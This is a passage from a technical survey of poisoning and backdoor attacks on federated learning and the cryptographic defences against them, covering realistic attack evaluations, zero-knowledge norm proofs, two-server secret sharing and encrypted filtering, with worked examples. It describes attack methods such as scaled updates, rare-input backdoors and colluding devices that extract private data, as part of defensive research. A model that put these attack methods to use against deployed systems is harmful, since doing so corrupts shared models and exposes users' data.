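Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, re-examined backdoors under conditions meant to resemble real deployments. Their software, TFLlib, simulates 100 devices and picks ten at random per round, so attackers may not take part in a given round. Data is spread unevenly across devices, slower devices do less local training, and devices with poor connections may fail to upload. Attackers make up between 1% and 10% of the devices and cannot see honest updates. The researchers compared this with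 an ideal setting that has evenly spread data, identical devices and reliable connections.

Chen and colleagues also scored attacks differently. They averaged a backdoor's success over the last tenth of training, measured how much it fluctuated, and checked how the attack affected normal accuracy. Many papers instead report success in the final round, which may be unusually high by chance.

In the ideal setting, several attacks succeeded almost every time on many of the six datasets. In the realistic setting, the results depended heavily on the dataset. Several attacks still did well on CIFAR-10, film reviews and news articles. On hospital records, only the attack from *Attack of the Tails* worked consistently, and three others had much lower success rates. On shopping records, an attack that divides the trigger among several devices had a high success rate at one particular share of attackers,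 but the model's accuracy on normal inputs collapsed at that share, and an operator would notice that. More attackers did not always make an attack more successful.

The comparison changes several conditions at once, so it cannot show which of them weakened the attacks. The findings are mostly qualitative, with charts and few exact figures. TFLlib also includes untargeted attacks, but Chen and colleagues left those results out as incomplete, so their work cannot confirm or contradict the accuracy losses that Shejwalkar and colleagues reported. They tested only plain averaging, without any defence.

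The attacker that the 2026 study treats as realistic is also far stronger than the one in the earlier study. Its CIFAR-10 training ran for 2,000 rounds, so a single compromised device among the 100 would be selected about 200 times. In the earlier CIFAR-10 test, with 0.01% of devices compromised, the attackers could expect to be selected a total of 2.5 times. Attacks that fail under the 2026 conditions would probably do no better at production rates of compromise, but those that succeed might fail at those rates.

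Many researchers still assume much larger shares of malicious devices. *XFED* (April 2026), an attack paper, simulates 10,000 devices, 20% of them malicious, and picks 100 per round. It suggests that some rounds may contain no attackers, but with 20 expected per round, the chance of that in any given round is less than one in a billion.

### How many devices an attacker needs

Chen and colleagues calculate that if a server randomly picks ten of 100 devices per round, an attacker must control at least 71 of the 100 to have a 99% chance of getting at least four bad devices into a round.

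The number 71 is correct if the server can pick the same device twice in a round. If m devices are bad, each pick is then bad with probability p = m/100, and the chance of fewer than four bad picks is

(1 − p)¹⁰ + 10·p·(1 − p)⁹ + 45·p²·(1 − p)⁸ + 120·p³·(1 − p)⁷

This is 1.06% with m = 70, which is slightly too high, and 0.87% with m = 71. A real server would pick ten different devices, so the attacker would need 69.

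The more important assumption is that the attacker needs four bad devices in any given round. An attacker who can wait needs far fewer bad devices. With ten bad devices out of 100, the chance of at least four in a given round is only 0.8%, but the chance of this happening at least once in 500 rounds is about 98%. The 2018 attack needed one device in one round, and a single bad device among the 100 would take part in about one round in ten.

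A second example has the same weakness. Chen and colleagues put the chance of an attack lasting five rounds at 0.1⁵, or 0.001%, but that is the chance that one particular device takes part in five particular rounds. An attacker who has ten devices and can use any of them has about a 13% chance of having at least one in each of the five rounds.

Random device selection makes coordinated attacks much harder to plan, and many attack papers ignore it. It protects a model best when the attack needs several devices at once, or when honest training quickly erases the effect of one upload.

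### What the platforms offer

Chen and colleagues also surveyed 14 software platforms for federated learning, all of which offer plain federated averaging. The table gives counts for the protections that the survey lists.

| | Company platforms (9) | Academic platforms (5) |
|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | 7 | 5 |
| Secure aggregation | 4 | 3 |
| A robust aggregation rule | 2 | 1 |

The three platforms with a robust rule, IBM's, Alibaba's and Flower, all offer Krum. This is a surprising choice, because Shejwalkar and colleagues report that Krum reached only 46.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with uneven data and no attack, compared with 86.6% for plain averaging. They also wrote in 2021 that averaging was the only rule in use in real applications.

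The survey covers the features the software offers, which may differ from those its users turn on. Its entry for Google is TensorFlow Federated, a simulator, and lists neither secure aggregation nor any defence against poisoning. However, Google's production system has used secure aggregation for years, and Sun and colleagues published code for clipping in TensorFlow Federated in 2019.

Chen and colleagues ruled out the scaling on which model replacement depends, arguing that a server could often spot an enlarged update because more than half of the company platforms lack secure aggregation. Leaving out scaling may partly explain why replacement did badly in their tests. But their argument is weaker than it looks, because all seven company platforms that are more than simulators list secure aggregation, homomorphic encryption or multi-party computation, a family of methods for calculating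 jointly on private inputs. Any of these can hide individual updates from the server.

### Has anyone poisoned a deployed system?

There seems to be no well-documented public case of a poisoning attack on a federated system in use. Neither Shejwalkar and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues cite a confirmed attack, although one would have been relevant to both. According to its abstract, *Real-World Case Studies of Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications* (Sonawane, Shinde and colleagues, 2025) covers examples from healthcare, finance, connected devices and autonomous vehicles, each drawing on "documented incidents, academic research, or industry reports". But the abstract names no incident, and a case based on academic research may be a simulation.

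Attacks may be rare because someone who controls thousands of phones can make money more directly. Shejwalkar and colleagues mention stealing passwords, advertising fraud and ransomware. An insider who could alter an app on a tenth of all phones could probably also alter the server.

But the lack of reports is only weak evidence against quiet attacks. An operator would notice a model that stopped working but would have no obvious reason to tell the public. A loss of two or three points of accuracy looks like the result of a hard task or poorly chosen settings. A backdoor doesn't show up in ordinary tests, and if secure aggregation hides the updates, the operator cannot trace it to the device that sent it.

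## Proving that a hidden update stays within limits

Norm clipping stops many attacks, but a server that uses secure aggregation sees only masked updates and cannot measure their norms. A device can instead attach a zero-knowledge proof that its update's norm is within the limit. The proof reveals nothing else about the update, and the server rejects any upload without a valid proof.

*RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) builds such proofs into a version of Google's secure aggregation protocol. Honest devices have to shorten their own long updates before sending them, because the server can only accept or reject an update and cannot clip it.

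### Committing to a number

A device could cheat by proving something about a harmless update and then uploading a different one. To prevent this, it first publishes a commitment, a value that fixes a number without revealing it. The Pedersen commitment to a number x is

C(x, r) = gˣ · hʳ

where r is a random number that the device keeps secret, and g and h are public constants in a number system like the one used for Diffie-Hellman key exchange. For every possible x, some r gives the same commitment, so the commitment alone reveals nothing about x. But a device that could open it to a second number would have found a way to write h as a power of g, and nobody knows how to compute that power in a large enough system.

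Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their contents:

C(x₁, r₁) · C(x₂, r₂) = C(x₁ + x₂, r₁ + r₂)

For example, take g = 2 and h = 3 and calculate modulo 23. (A real system would use numbers of about 250 bits.) A commitment to 3 with r = 4 is 2³ · 3⁴, which equals 4. A commitment to 5 with r = 2 is 2⁵ · 3², which equals 12. Their product is 48, which reduces to 2, and this is also the commitment to 8 with r = 6. A server can therefore add up committed updates without opening any of them, as secure aggregation requires.

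### From a range proof to a length limit

A range proof shows that a committed number lies between two limits. The prover can write the number in binary, commit to each bit, and prove that every bit is 0 or 1 and that the bits together represent the number. A number with eight such bits must lie between 0 and 255. RoFL uses a proof system called Bulletproofs, which combines the range proofs for all the weights into one short proof. For 262,144 weights of eight bits each, this proof consists of 46 group elements, or about 1.5 kilobytes.

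This is enough to limit each weight's change separately. To limit the length of the whole update, the device also commits to the square of each entry and proves that each square matches its entry. The server multiplies these commitments to get a commitment to the sum of squares, and the device proves that this sum is below the square of the length limit.

The device still has to limit each entry, because the arithmetic wraps around. Modulo 101, for instance, the update (10, 1) has a squared length of 100 + 1 = 101, which wraps around to 0. Without a limit on each entry, an attacker could make an enormous update look short.

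Suppose the five-device example keeps the length limit of 1.5 used for clipping. Commitments hold whole numbers, so each device multiplies its update by 100. The scaled update's squared length may then be at most 150², or 22,500.

| Device | Scaled update | Squared length | Room below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (100, 90) | 18,100 | 4,400 |
| 2 | (110, 100) | 22,100 | 400 |
| 3 | (90, 110) | 20,200 | 2,300 |
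| 4 | (100, 100) | 20,000 | 2,500 |
| 5 | (−900, 100) | 820,000 | −797,500 |
| 5, shortened | (−149, 17) | 22,490 | 10 |

In the original units, device 5's update has a squared length of 82, which exceeds the limit of 2.25, so the device cannot produce a proof that the server will accept. If the attacker shortens the same update to the limit, the proof is valid and the average of all five updates is about (0.50, 0.83), the same as with clipping. The proof does not show whether an update points in a harmful direction.

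### Tying the proof to the masked upload

In Google's protocol, a device uploads its update plus a mask. Proving that it generated the mask correctly would take far too much computation, because the mask comes from key exchanges and a pseudorandom generator. Lycklama and colleagues avoided this by making the commitment itself the upload, with the mask as its random number. For each entry x with mask r, the device sends two values:

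gˣ · hʳ and gʳ

The proof applies to the first value, so the device cannot upload a different update from the one it proved to be short. The server multiplies the first values from all the devices and gets g to the power of the summed updates, times h to the power of the summed masks. Secure aggregation gives the server the sum of the masks, so it can remove the second factor. It must then recover the summed update from a power of g. This is infeasible in general, but each entry of the sum fits in about 32 bits, and the server recovered all 262,144 entries in 0.39 seconds.

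The second values are used to check the masks. Their product should equal g raised to the sum of the masks. If it does not, some device used a mask other than the one it had agreed on, and the server abandons the round and starts again with other devices. The check covers only the total, so it does not identify which device used the false mask. A malicious device therefore cannot use a false mask to corrupt the model, but it can waste a round each time the server selects it.

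### What the limit stopped

Lycklama and colleagues tested how well a limit on update length prevents backdoors. They simulated 3,383 devices for handwritten digits and 100 for CIFAR-10 photographs, and the server picked 30 and 40 devices per round, respectively. Without a limit, one attacker taking part in a single round could plant a backdoor by multiplying its update by 30 for the digits or 100 for the photographs. Limits of 4 for the digits and 5 for the photographs stopped this, even when the attacker knew the limit and used one of three methods designed to work within it.

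An attacker who took part in every round was harder to stop. Without a limit, the model misread ordinary 7s as 1s more than 95% of the time and classified green cars as birds more than 80% of the time. Limits of 1 and 5 prevented these backdoors with hardly any loss of normal accuracy. Limits of 10 and 30 were too loose, while limits of 0.1 and 1 slowed training because honest devices had to shorten their updates too much.

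A fixed limit also becomes looser as training goes on, since honest updates get shorter. In RoFL, devices can instead report the lengths of their updates, and the server sets the limit at 1.5 times the median. False reports from a minority of devices can move the median only within the range of the honest reports. The server learns the approximate length of each device's update, which the team considered a minor loss of privacy.

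With this limit, the digit backdoor almost never worked when attackers made up 6.6% or less of the participants in each round, but it succeeded more than half the time when they made up 26.7%. The attack on the photographs remained weak with 5% attackers and succeeded more than half the time with 50%.

Backdoors for rare inputs got past the limit. The attacker targeted 7s written with a crossbar, as many Europeans write them, and photographs of Southwest Airlines planes, which the model was meant to classify as trucks. A single upload failed, but an attacker who took part in every round reached a 50% success rate after 75 rounds for the digits and 500 for the planes. Backdoors for common inputs stayed below 10%. The attacker did not need to tamper with the update, because training normally on mislabelled examples worked about as well.

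An attacker can create rare inputs by altering common ones. When the team added a small pixel pattern to common images, the backdoor's success rate rose by more than 85 percentage points on the digits and 25 on the photographs.

Lycklama and colleagues argue that an attacker would need more than 1% of all devices to take part so persistently, which means hundreds of thousands in a large deployment. That is a reasonable defence of the limit for a keyboard used on a billion phones, but not for a fixed group of a hundred roadside sensors, where one compromised device would take part repeatedly.

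### What the proofs cost

For an update of 262,144 entries, the length proof took 157 seconds on a machine with 16 virtual processors and 514 seconds on one with two. Each device had to upload 75 megabytes, 72 times as much as the plain update. The server needed about 20 seconds per device to check the proofs and combine the commitments.

Proving time depends heavily on the proof system. For an update with only 8,192 entries, proving that every entry was within its limit took 5.5 seconds with Bulletproofs and 610 seconds with Groth16, a general-purpose system whose proofs are much smaller.

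The team found two ways to reduce the work. For a limit on each weight, the server can wait until the devices have committed to their updates, then ask for proofs about a random sample of entries. If 0.5% of the entries are over the limit, a sample of about 3,700 has roughly a one in 100 million chance of missing them all. Sampling cut the device's time from 154 seconds to 9. However, an attack that changes fewer entries may escape detection. The backdoors that alter only the weights of a few rare words are probably one example, since those weights can be a tiny fraction of a text model. Sampling also cannot enforce a limit on total length, because one unchecked entry could make the sum of squares wrap around.

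When the limit is on an update's total length, a device can instead train a smaller set of numbers, which a fixed random matrix converts into changes to all the weights. The matrix preserves length, so limiting the smaller set also limits the full update. On the larger photograph model, this reduced the count of trained numbers from 273,000 to 40,000 but lowered accuracy from 86% to 82%.

The table gives the time per round, including training, with 48 devices on fast cloud machines. The team extrapolated the full length-proof times for the two largest models.

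| Model | Weights | Secure aggregation alone | Full length proof | Compressed length proof | Limit per weight, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 19,000 | 2 s | 131 s | 26 s | 20 s |
| Small photograph model | 62,000 | 2 s | 280 s | 53 s | 38 s |
| Larger photograph model | 273,000 | 21 s | 2,250 s | 208 s | 131 s |
| Text model | 818,000 | 881 s | 5,623 s | not tested | 1,114 s |

The sampled checks increased the time for the text model by only about a quarter, mainly because training it was already slow. The server can also save time by checking one round's proofs while the devices train for the next, if it waits for the result before unmasking the new sum.

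This overhead is too high for most phones, although Lycklama and colleagues call it practical for real deployments. At the measured rates, each device training a next-word model with five million weights would have to upload about 1.4 gigabytes per round. The length proof would take about two and three-quarter hours on the weaker machine. A hospital server could handle this, but a phone that is idle and charging for a few hours a night could not do it for many rounds.

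### Devices that check one another

RoFL's efficient proofs cover only limits on size. *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) lets the server enforce any condition on a single update, provided the condition can be written as additions and multiplications with public parameters. For example, the server could require every update to point roughly the same way as a public reference. The median and Krum do not fit this format because they compare hidden updates from several devices.

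EIFFeL turns the other devices into checkers under the server's supervision:

1. Each device splits its update, and a proof that it meets the condition, into secret shares and sends one share of each to every other device.
2. The other devices each carry out the check on their own shares and report the results.
3. The server combines the results and decides which updates are valid.
4. The devices add up their shares of the valid updates, and the server recovers only the total.

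The server can recover the right answer even if some of the checkers lie, because Shamir's shares also work as an error-correcting code. Out of n shares, q can be wrong provided that 2q < n − t + 1, where t is the number of shares needed to recover a secret. To keep m conspirators from reading an update, t has to be m + 1. If all m also lie about the check, the condition becomes 3m < n. EIFFeL can therefore tolerate about 33 malicious devices out of 100 if none drop out. It removes invalid updates and finishes the round, whereas a false mask in RoFL forces a restart.

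Using EIFFeL, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues trained a digit classifier in 2.4 seconds per round with 100 devices, ten of them malicious. But each device must process shares from all the others, and the work quickly becomes unmanageable as models grow. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2023) wrote their own version of EIFFeL for *Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs* because the original code was not public. In their tests with 10,000 weights and 100 devices, each device took 161 seconds and exchanged 1.25 gigabytes of data.

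### Cheaper length proofs

In *ACORN*, Bell, Gascón and colleagues (2023), mostly at Google, reduced the communication needed by adding proofs to a form of secure aggregation whose uploads are only slightly longer than the plain updates. They report less than 80 seconds of computation per device for updates with 250,000 entries.

ACORN uses Lagrange's theorem that every non-negative whole number is the sum of four squares, rather than splitting numbers into bits. Device 1 in the example is 4,400 units below the limit, and 4,400 = 66² + 6² + 2² + 2². The device shows that it is within the limit by proving that it knows four such numbers, without revealing them. Device 5 would need four squares that add up to −797,500, which is impossible. The work this method requires does not depend on how many bits the entries have.

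Zhu and colleagues went further with their own system, RiseFL, which estimates an update's length from a small number of random projections. Once the devices have committed to their updates, everyone generates the same k random vectors a₁ to aₖ, whose entries follow a standard normal distribution. Each device multiplies its update u by every vector, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get k numbers. On average,

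(a₁ · u)² + (a₂ · u)² + … + (aₖ · u)² = k · ‖u‖²

The device then proves that this sum is below a threshold, which takes range proofs for about k numbers instead of one for every weight. With k = 1,000, the estimate of the squared length is typically off by about 4.5%. The devices have already committed to their updates, so they cannot adapt them to the vectors. The server cannot choose revealing vectors such as (1, 0, …, 0), which would isolate a single weight, because a hash function generates all the vectors from one random number supplied by the server and the devices' public keys.

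Zhu and colleagues wanted an honest device to fail the test less than once in 2¹²⁸ attempts, so they set the threshold well above the expected value, which lets some oversized updates pass. With 1,000 vectors, an update 1.2 times as long as the limit will very probably pass, while one 1.4 times as long will almost certainly fail. In the example, device 5 could send an update of length 1.8 instead of 1.5. Compared with a strict limit, an attacker can expect to do at most 24% more damage with 1,000 vectors, or 8% more with 9,000.

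The team compared all four systems on one thread of a laptop processor, with 100,000 weights and 100 devices, ten of them malicious.

| System | Time per device | Data per device | Server time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIFFeL | 1,536 s | 12,500 MB | 19 s |
| RoFL | 502 s | 36.6 MB | 8,563 s |
| ACORN | 261 s | 0.3 MB | 5,091 s |
| RiseFL | 9 s | 3.5 MB | 219 s |

RiseFL's advantage is large, but its designers ran the comparison, and the other teams reported better times for their systems on other hardware than the comparison shows. With a million weights, only RiseFL could run in the laptop's 16 gigabytes of memory. Each device needed 79 seconds, mostly to commit to each weight, and used 31 megabytes of data. The server needed 22 minutes. These figures make a limit on an update's length plausible for models of that size, although larger ones would still be difficult for phones.

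RiseFL also removes malicious devices and finishes the round, provided that most devices are honest. Zhu and colleagues tested it against mislabelled data and against updates that attackers had reversed, enlarged or made noisy. Accuracy was close to that of a server that could read and check every update. They did not test backdoors for rare inputs, and a slightly looser version of the same limit is unlikely to stop them. The method can also check an update's cosine similarity to a public reference, so a server could screen hidden updates by direction as well as length, although an attacker would also know the reference.

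### Later protocols

ACORN-robust, a variant of ACORN, can complete a sum despite malicious devices, but the number of exchanges it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of devices. *Armadillo*, a 2025 protocol, keeps this number constant. Its server can still check limits on each of an update's entries or on its total length, and always gets the sum of the valid updates.

A quantum computer could also break the cryptography. RoFL's uploads include gʳ, so anyone who stored them and later had such a machine could work out the masks and read the updates. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses lattice-based encryption, which researchers expect to withstand quantum computers. Devices in this scheme prove that their updates stay within limits on each entry, total length and cosine similarity.

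Liu and colleagues combine a limit on updates with watermarks in the training images that record when and where someone claims to have taken them. The watermarks address tampered data, which the limit can miss. But a watermark only shows that the holder of a secret key vouched for the time and place, not that the image's content is genuine.

### When the server has to prove its work

Device owners may also want proof that the server filtered their updates as promised. Han and colleagues' anomaly detector included such a proof, but its checks covered only one layer of the network. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, September 2026) presented a protocol that covers the whole update and the final average.

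Each device scales its update to a standard length, publishes commitments to the scaled entries and the original length, and sends those values to the server. The server sums the scaled updates to get a reference w̄, computes each update's cosine similarity to it, and excludes any update whose similarity is below a threshold T. It then restores the accepted updates to their original lengths and averages them.

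In the running example, the scaled updates add up to about (1.83, 2.93). The honest devices have similarities of 0.96 to 0.99, and the attacker has −0.43. With a threshold of 0.903, the value used in the team's speed tests, the server excludes only the attacker. Without scaling, the reference would point towards (−1, 1), and the attacker would score 0.78 while the honest devices scored close to 0.

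Division and square roots are awkward to prove, so the server instead proves two equivalent conditions for each update wᵢ that it accepts:

(w̄ · wᵢ)² ≥ T² · ‖w̄‖² · ‖wᵢ‖² and w̄ · wᵢ ≥ 0

The second condition is necessary because squaring removes the minus sign from updates that point the wrong way. The server also proves that it averaged exactly the accepted updates. Anyone can verify the proofs against the published commitments, but the proofs do not reveal which updates the server excluded, or how many. Hiding this information makes it harder for attackers to find the threshold by trial and error, but an honest device with unusual data also cannot tell from the proofs that the server is excluding its updates.

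The filter checks direction but not length. Because the server restores each update's original length, a malicious device could send a very long update that points in roughly the right direction. A complete defence would also need a length limit, like the one in RoFL.

Lesaignoux and colleagues tested six attacks on three datasets, with 10% to 40% of the devices malicious. With their filter, accuracy averaged 2.7 percentage points lower than with plain averaging and no attack, within the 4% given in the paper's abstract. The coordinate-wise median lost 2.8 points in the same tests, so the filter's main advantage is that the server can prove it applied the rule. On one synthetic dataset, however, accuracy fell from 92% to about 80% under one of the attacks when 40% of devices were malicious. None of the tests used a backdoor.

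The team estimated how long the proofs would take on a cloud server.

| Weights | Devices | Time to create the proof | Time to verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 108 s | 9 s |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 147 s | 86 s |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 359 s | 84 s |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,803 s | 842 s |

These times assume that the server does not help a malicious device get a wrongly scaled update accepted. To rule that out, each device can prove that it scaled its update correctly, which takes an estimated 156 seconds for a million weights. With 1,000 devices, verifying all the proofs would add 28 minutes.

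The overhead may be acceptable for a group of hospitals training a model over several weeks. However, Lesaignoux and colleagues deliberately left out secure aggregation, so the server reads every update in plain form. The protocol suits participants who trust the server with their updates but want to check its calculations.

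## Filtering updates that stay encrypted or split between two servers

Proofs from single devices cannot replace Krum or the median. To run either rule privately, a system has to compute on updates that nobody can read. Devices can either split each update between two servers that do not share their halves with each other, or use homomorphic encryption, which lets a single server add and multiply numbers without decrypting them.

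### Calculating with shares

*Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2020) uses two servers. Each device splits every entry of its update into two shares that add up to the entry modulo some number, say 1,000. To split −9, a device sends a random share, such as 637, to server 1 and the rest, −9 − 637 = −646, or 354 modulo 1,000, to server 2. Like a masked upload, a single share reveals nothing about the −9.

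In the running example, device 5's update has −9 for the first weight, and device 4's has 1. The servers can calculate with these numbers as follows.

| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Total (modulo 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device 5's entry | 637 | 354 | 991, or −9 |
| Device 4's entry | 280 | 721 | 1 |
| Sum | 917 | 75 | 992, or −8 |
| Difference | 357 | 633 | 990, or −10 |
| Difference squared | 693 | 407 | 100 |

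To compute the sum and the difference, each server adds or subtracts its own shares. Squaring is harder because (357 + 633)² includes the term 2 × 357 × 633, which neither server can calculate alone.

The servers therefore prepare random numbers a and b in advance, along with the product a·b, and hold all three as shares. To multiply x by y, they reveal e = x − a and f = y − b to each other. These differences look random because a and b are random. The product is then

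x·y = e·f + e·b + f·a + a·b

Both servers know e and f, so each can calculate its share of the right-hand side on its own. In the example, x and y are both −10. If a is 23 and b is 41, the servers reveal −33 and −51, and the formula gives 1,683 − 1,353 − 1,173 + 943 = 100. Both devices propose 1 for the second weight, so their difference there is zero and the squared distance between their updates is 100.

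### Running Krum on two servers

With these operations, the two servers can run any rule that depends only on distances:

1. Each device sends one share of its update to each server.
2. The servers calculate shares of the squared distance between every pair of updates. Server 1 sends its shares to server 2, which can then read the distances.
3. Server 2 applies the rule, which gives each update a weight. Krum gives one update a weight of 1 and the others 0.
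4. Server 2 splits the weights into shares. The servers multiply them by the updates, add up the results, and let only server 1 put the total together.
5. Server 1 publishes the new model.

The result is exactly what the rule would have produced from readable updates. Apart from numbers that look random, the parties learn the following.

| Party | What it learns |
|---|---|
| Server 1 | the combined update and the new model |
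| Server 2 | all pairwise distances, the weight of each update, and the published model |
| Devices | the new model |

Each device sends one message to each server, which at most doubles its upload, and the servers need no recovery step if a device drops out. He et al. tested the method with Krum on a laptop, using five devices and a neural network of 1.2 million weights, and found that it added a moderate amount of time.

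They argue that the distances reveal little about the updates, because shifting or rotating all the updates together would leave every distance unchanged. According to the paper, server 2 cannot reconstruct any update, even if it also sees the shared model. That claim is wrong for Krum, which outputs a single device's update. Server 2 knows which device Krum selected, so it can recover that device's update from the change in the published model. Multi-Krum largely avoids this problem by averaging many updates.

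Server 2 can also learn more by working with malicious devices. Suppose one accomplice sends (0, 0) and another sends (1, 0). Device 1's update, (1.0, 0.9), has squared distances of 1.81 and 0.81 from them. For any update with first entry x, the first squared distance minus the second is 2x − 1. Here the difference is 1, so server 2 knows that x is 1.0. Two accomplices could target the weight of one rare word this way to find out who had typed it.

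He and colleagues allow for such collusion in one part of the paper, but elsewhere assume that the servers have no incentive to collude. More generally, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Scheme With Mitigating Model Poisoning Attacks*, found that schemes with two honest-but-curious servers still leak private information when malicious devices attack the model. Such servers follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from the messages they receive.

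The 2020 paper also describes a version in which a third server helps the other two sort the distances without any of them seeing the values. This version requires more communication between the servers and still publishes whatever the rule selects.

### When one of the servers cheats

A server that breaks the protocol can learn much more. For instance, it can introduce an error that changes the final total only if a certain hidden bit is 1, so a wrong total reveals that the bit is 1.

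Rathee, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *ELSA*, prevent this by having each device predict the servers' conversation. A device knows its own update and supplies the random numbers for multiplying, so it can work out almost every message that the servers should exchange while checking that update. It sends both servers a short digest of these messages. If the messages do not match the digest, the honest server drops the update before the outcome of any check can reveal something about it. (A malicious device could supply faulty random numbers, so the servers use up half of them to test the other half.)

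The digest does not cover the final addition. An error there changes the total by the same amount whatever the updates are, so a cheating server can corrupt the model but cannot read updates. It could also get all but one of the honest devices excluded, so the honest server refuses to release a total that covers too few devices.

ELSA uses the same filter as RoFL, which limits the length of each update and the size of each entry. Krum would not fit this design, because a device cannot predict messages that depend on other devices' updates. Rathee and colleagues compared ELSA's running times for 48 devices with those in the RoFL paper, which were measured on similar machines.

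| Weights | ELSA | RoFL |
|---|---|---|
| 62,000 | 1.9 s | 278 s |
| 273,000 | 7.3 s | 2,229 s |
| 818,000 | 18.1 s | 4,742 s |

Protecting privacy against a cheating server added only 7% to 25% to ELSA's running time. But with the largest model, the devices sent 6.3 gigabytes in total, or about 130 megabytes each. A phone uploading at 1 megabyte per second would need more than two minutes to send its share. Devices with slow connections can let the servers generate most of the random material, but this slows the servers.

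The speed depends on finding two operators that will not collude. Rathee and colleagues point out that Firefox telemetry and the analysis of COVID-19 exposure notifications already rely on separate operators. Both are good precedents for the trust arrangement, although they collect statistics rather than train models.

### Why comparing hidden numbers is expensive

The servers enforce ELSA's limit by checking whether the squared length minus the squared limit is negative. Each server holds a share of this difference, and they keep the difference hidden because revealing it would disclose the exact length. Its sign depends on the top bit of the sum of the two shares, and the carry into that bit can depend on every bit below it, so the servers have to run the whole addition bit by bit on hidden values, exchanging messages as they go.

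Encrypted numbers are hard to compare because homomorphic encryption provides only addition and multiplication, and the usual schemes limit how many multiplications can follow one another. Three successive multiplications can produce a polynomial of degree eight at most, which poorly approximates a function that jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold. Even if a server could make the comparison, it could not read the result, so it would have to compute both possible next steps and combine them.

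Batcher's odd-even mergesort, a standard method for sorting hidden data, takes 1,471 comparisons to sort 128 values. The coordinate-wise median needs a separate sort for every weight, so combining 128 updates to a model with a million weights takes about 1.5 billion comparisons.

Cosine similarity is much cheaper. If devices first scale their updates to length 1, as in the protocol that Wu and colleagues propose, the similarity of updates u and v is just

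u₁·v₁ + u₂·v₂ + … + u_d·v_d

which takes one multiplication per weight, none of which depends on another, followed by additions. Distances have a similar form. Designers therefore prefer rules that reduce each update, or each pair, to a single number and apply a threshold to it. Many also decrypt these few numbers before comparing them, which saves time but creates a leak. Another way to avoid encrypted comparisons is to filter readable sums over small groups of devices.

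### One server, with the devices as judges

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Dual Defense*, call the assumption of two servers that do not collude impractical. They use a single server, which never has the decryption key. Every device has a copy of the same key. Each round proceeds as follows:

1. Each device trains the model, scales the result to length 1 for scoring, and uploads it in encrypted form.
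2. The server takes the last layer of each uploaded model and calculates its cosine similarity to the last layer of the previous shared model. Both layers and the resulting score stay encrypted.
3. The server sends all the scores to the devices. Each device decrypts them and votes for the models that score above the mean.
4. The server averages the models that most devices voted for, still without decrypting them.
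5. The devices decrypt the new shared model and clip it before training again.

If more than half of the devices are honest, malicious ones cannot change the vote. If the shared model in the running example is again (10, 10) and the server compares whole models, the attacker's model scores 0.77 and the honest ones almost exactly 1. The mean score is 0.95, so only the attacker's model falls below it.

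Without the attacker, however, the mean would be about 0.99998, and the rule would exclude device 3, whose score is 0.99996. Some scores always fall below the mean unless all the scores are equal. If the scores are spread symmetrically, the rule would exclude about half of the honest devices in every round without an attack.

Xu and colleagues tested the system on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, with 100 devices and attacks from the first round. By default, 30% of the devices were malicious. The table shows the model's accuracy.

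| Method | Reversing the average | Small shifts in many weights | Scaling up updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0% | 10.1% | 0% |
| Krum | 69.1% | 73.7% | 70.0% |
| Median | 67.6% | 76.6% | 74.0% |
| Cosine filter, unencrypted | 81.9% | 83.0% | 81.1% |
| Dual Defense | 83.3% | 81.0% | 83.1% |

The encrypted filter did about as well as the unencrypted one. With 225,000 weights and ten devices per round, a round on handwritten digits took 12.4 seconds including training, compared with 10.3 for plain averaging.

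Scoring only the last layer saves time, but an attacker can hide changes in the other layers. On CIFAR-10 photographs, accuracy was 70.2% without an attack. The attack with small shifts reduced accuracy to 64.6% when the server scored only the last layer and to 69.7% when it scored all layers. Sixty rounds took about 51 minutes with last-layer scoring, 59 with all layers scored and 47 with plain averaging. Xu and colleagues did not test backdoors and left dropouts for later work.

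The server cannot check that a device scaled its model to length 1. An attacker who uploads a scoring layer ten times too long gets ten times the score, which could lift a weak positive score above the mean. Requiring the device to prove that the length is correct could prevent this.

As the published algorithm is written, a device can remove the noise meant to stop it from learning anything private from other devices' scores. The server adds the same noise to every device's layer, which shifts all the scores by the same amount. A device can calculate its own true score, subtract it from the noisy one to find the shift, and then correct everyone else's. The scores are only one number per device, but they show whose model is unusual. The uniform shift would also explain why even very strong noise did not disrupt the filter.

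The shared key is a more serious weakness. If any device gives it to the server, the server can decrypt every upload. An operator could get the key by enrolling its own phone, so the design suits a small group of hospitals or companies much better than a public app.

### Leaving the sorting to a key holder

In *Lancelot* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a separate key centre creates the keys and holds the only one that can decrypt, so the devices never have it. The server calculates encrypted distances between the models and sends them to the centre, which decrypts and sorts them. The centre returns an encrypted list of 1s and 0s that marks the selected models. The server multiplies each model by its entry and adds up the results without learning which models it included. The centre then decrypts the combined model and sends it to the devices.

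The key centre could decrypt every upload if it obtained them, so it has to stay independent of the server. Lancelot's trust assumptions are therefore close to those of the two-server design. Lancelot also has the same problem with Krum, because the centre knows which device's model it selected and then decrypts that model.

Lancelot took 3.65 seconds on graphics processors when using Krum with ten devices and a model of 61,706 weights. A version built on OpenFHE, a general encryption library, took 58.4 seconds, and the unencrypted calculation took 1.17 seconds. Lancelot was faster than the OpenFHE version because of its hardware as well as its better algorithms.

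Filtering takes far longer with more devices or a larger model. For the same small network, Multi-Krum took 63 seconds with 50 devices, and a median rule that selects whole models by distance took 194 seconds with 100 devices. The same median rule took almost 14 hours with ResNet-50, a much larger image network. Jiang and colleagues give these times per epoch, which appears to mean one round.

### Several servers that must decrypt together

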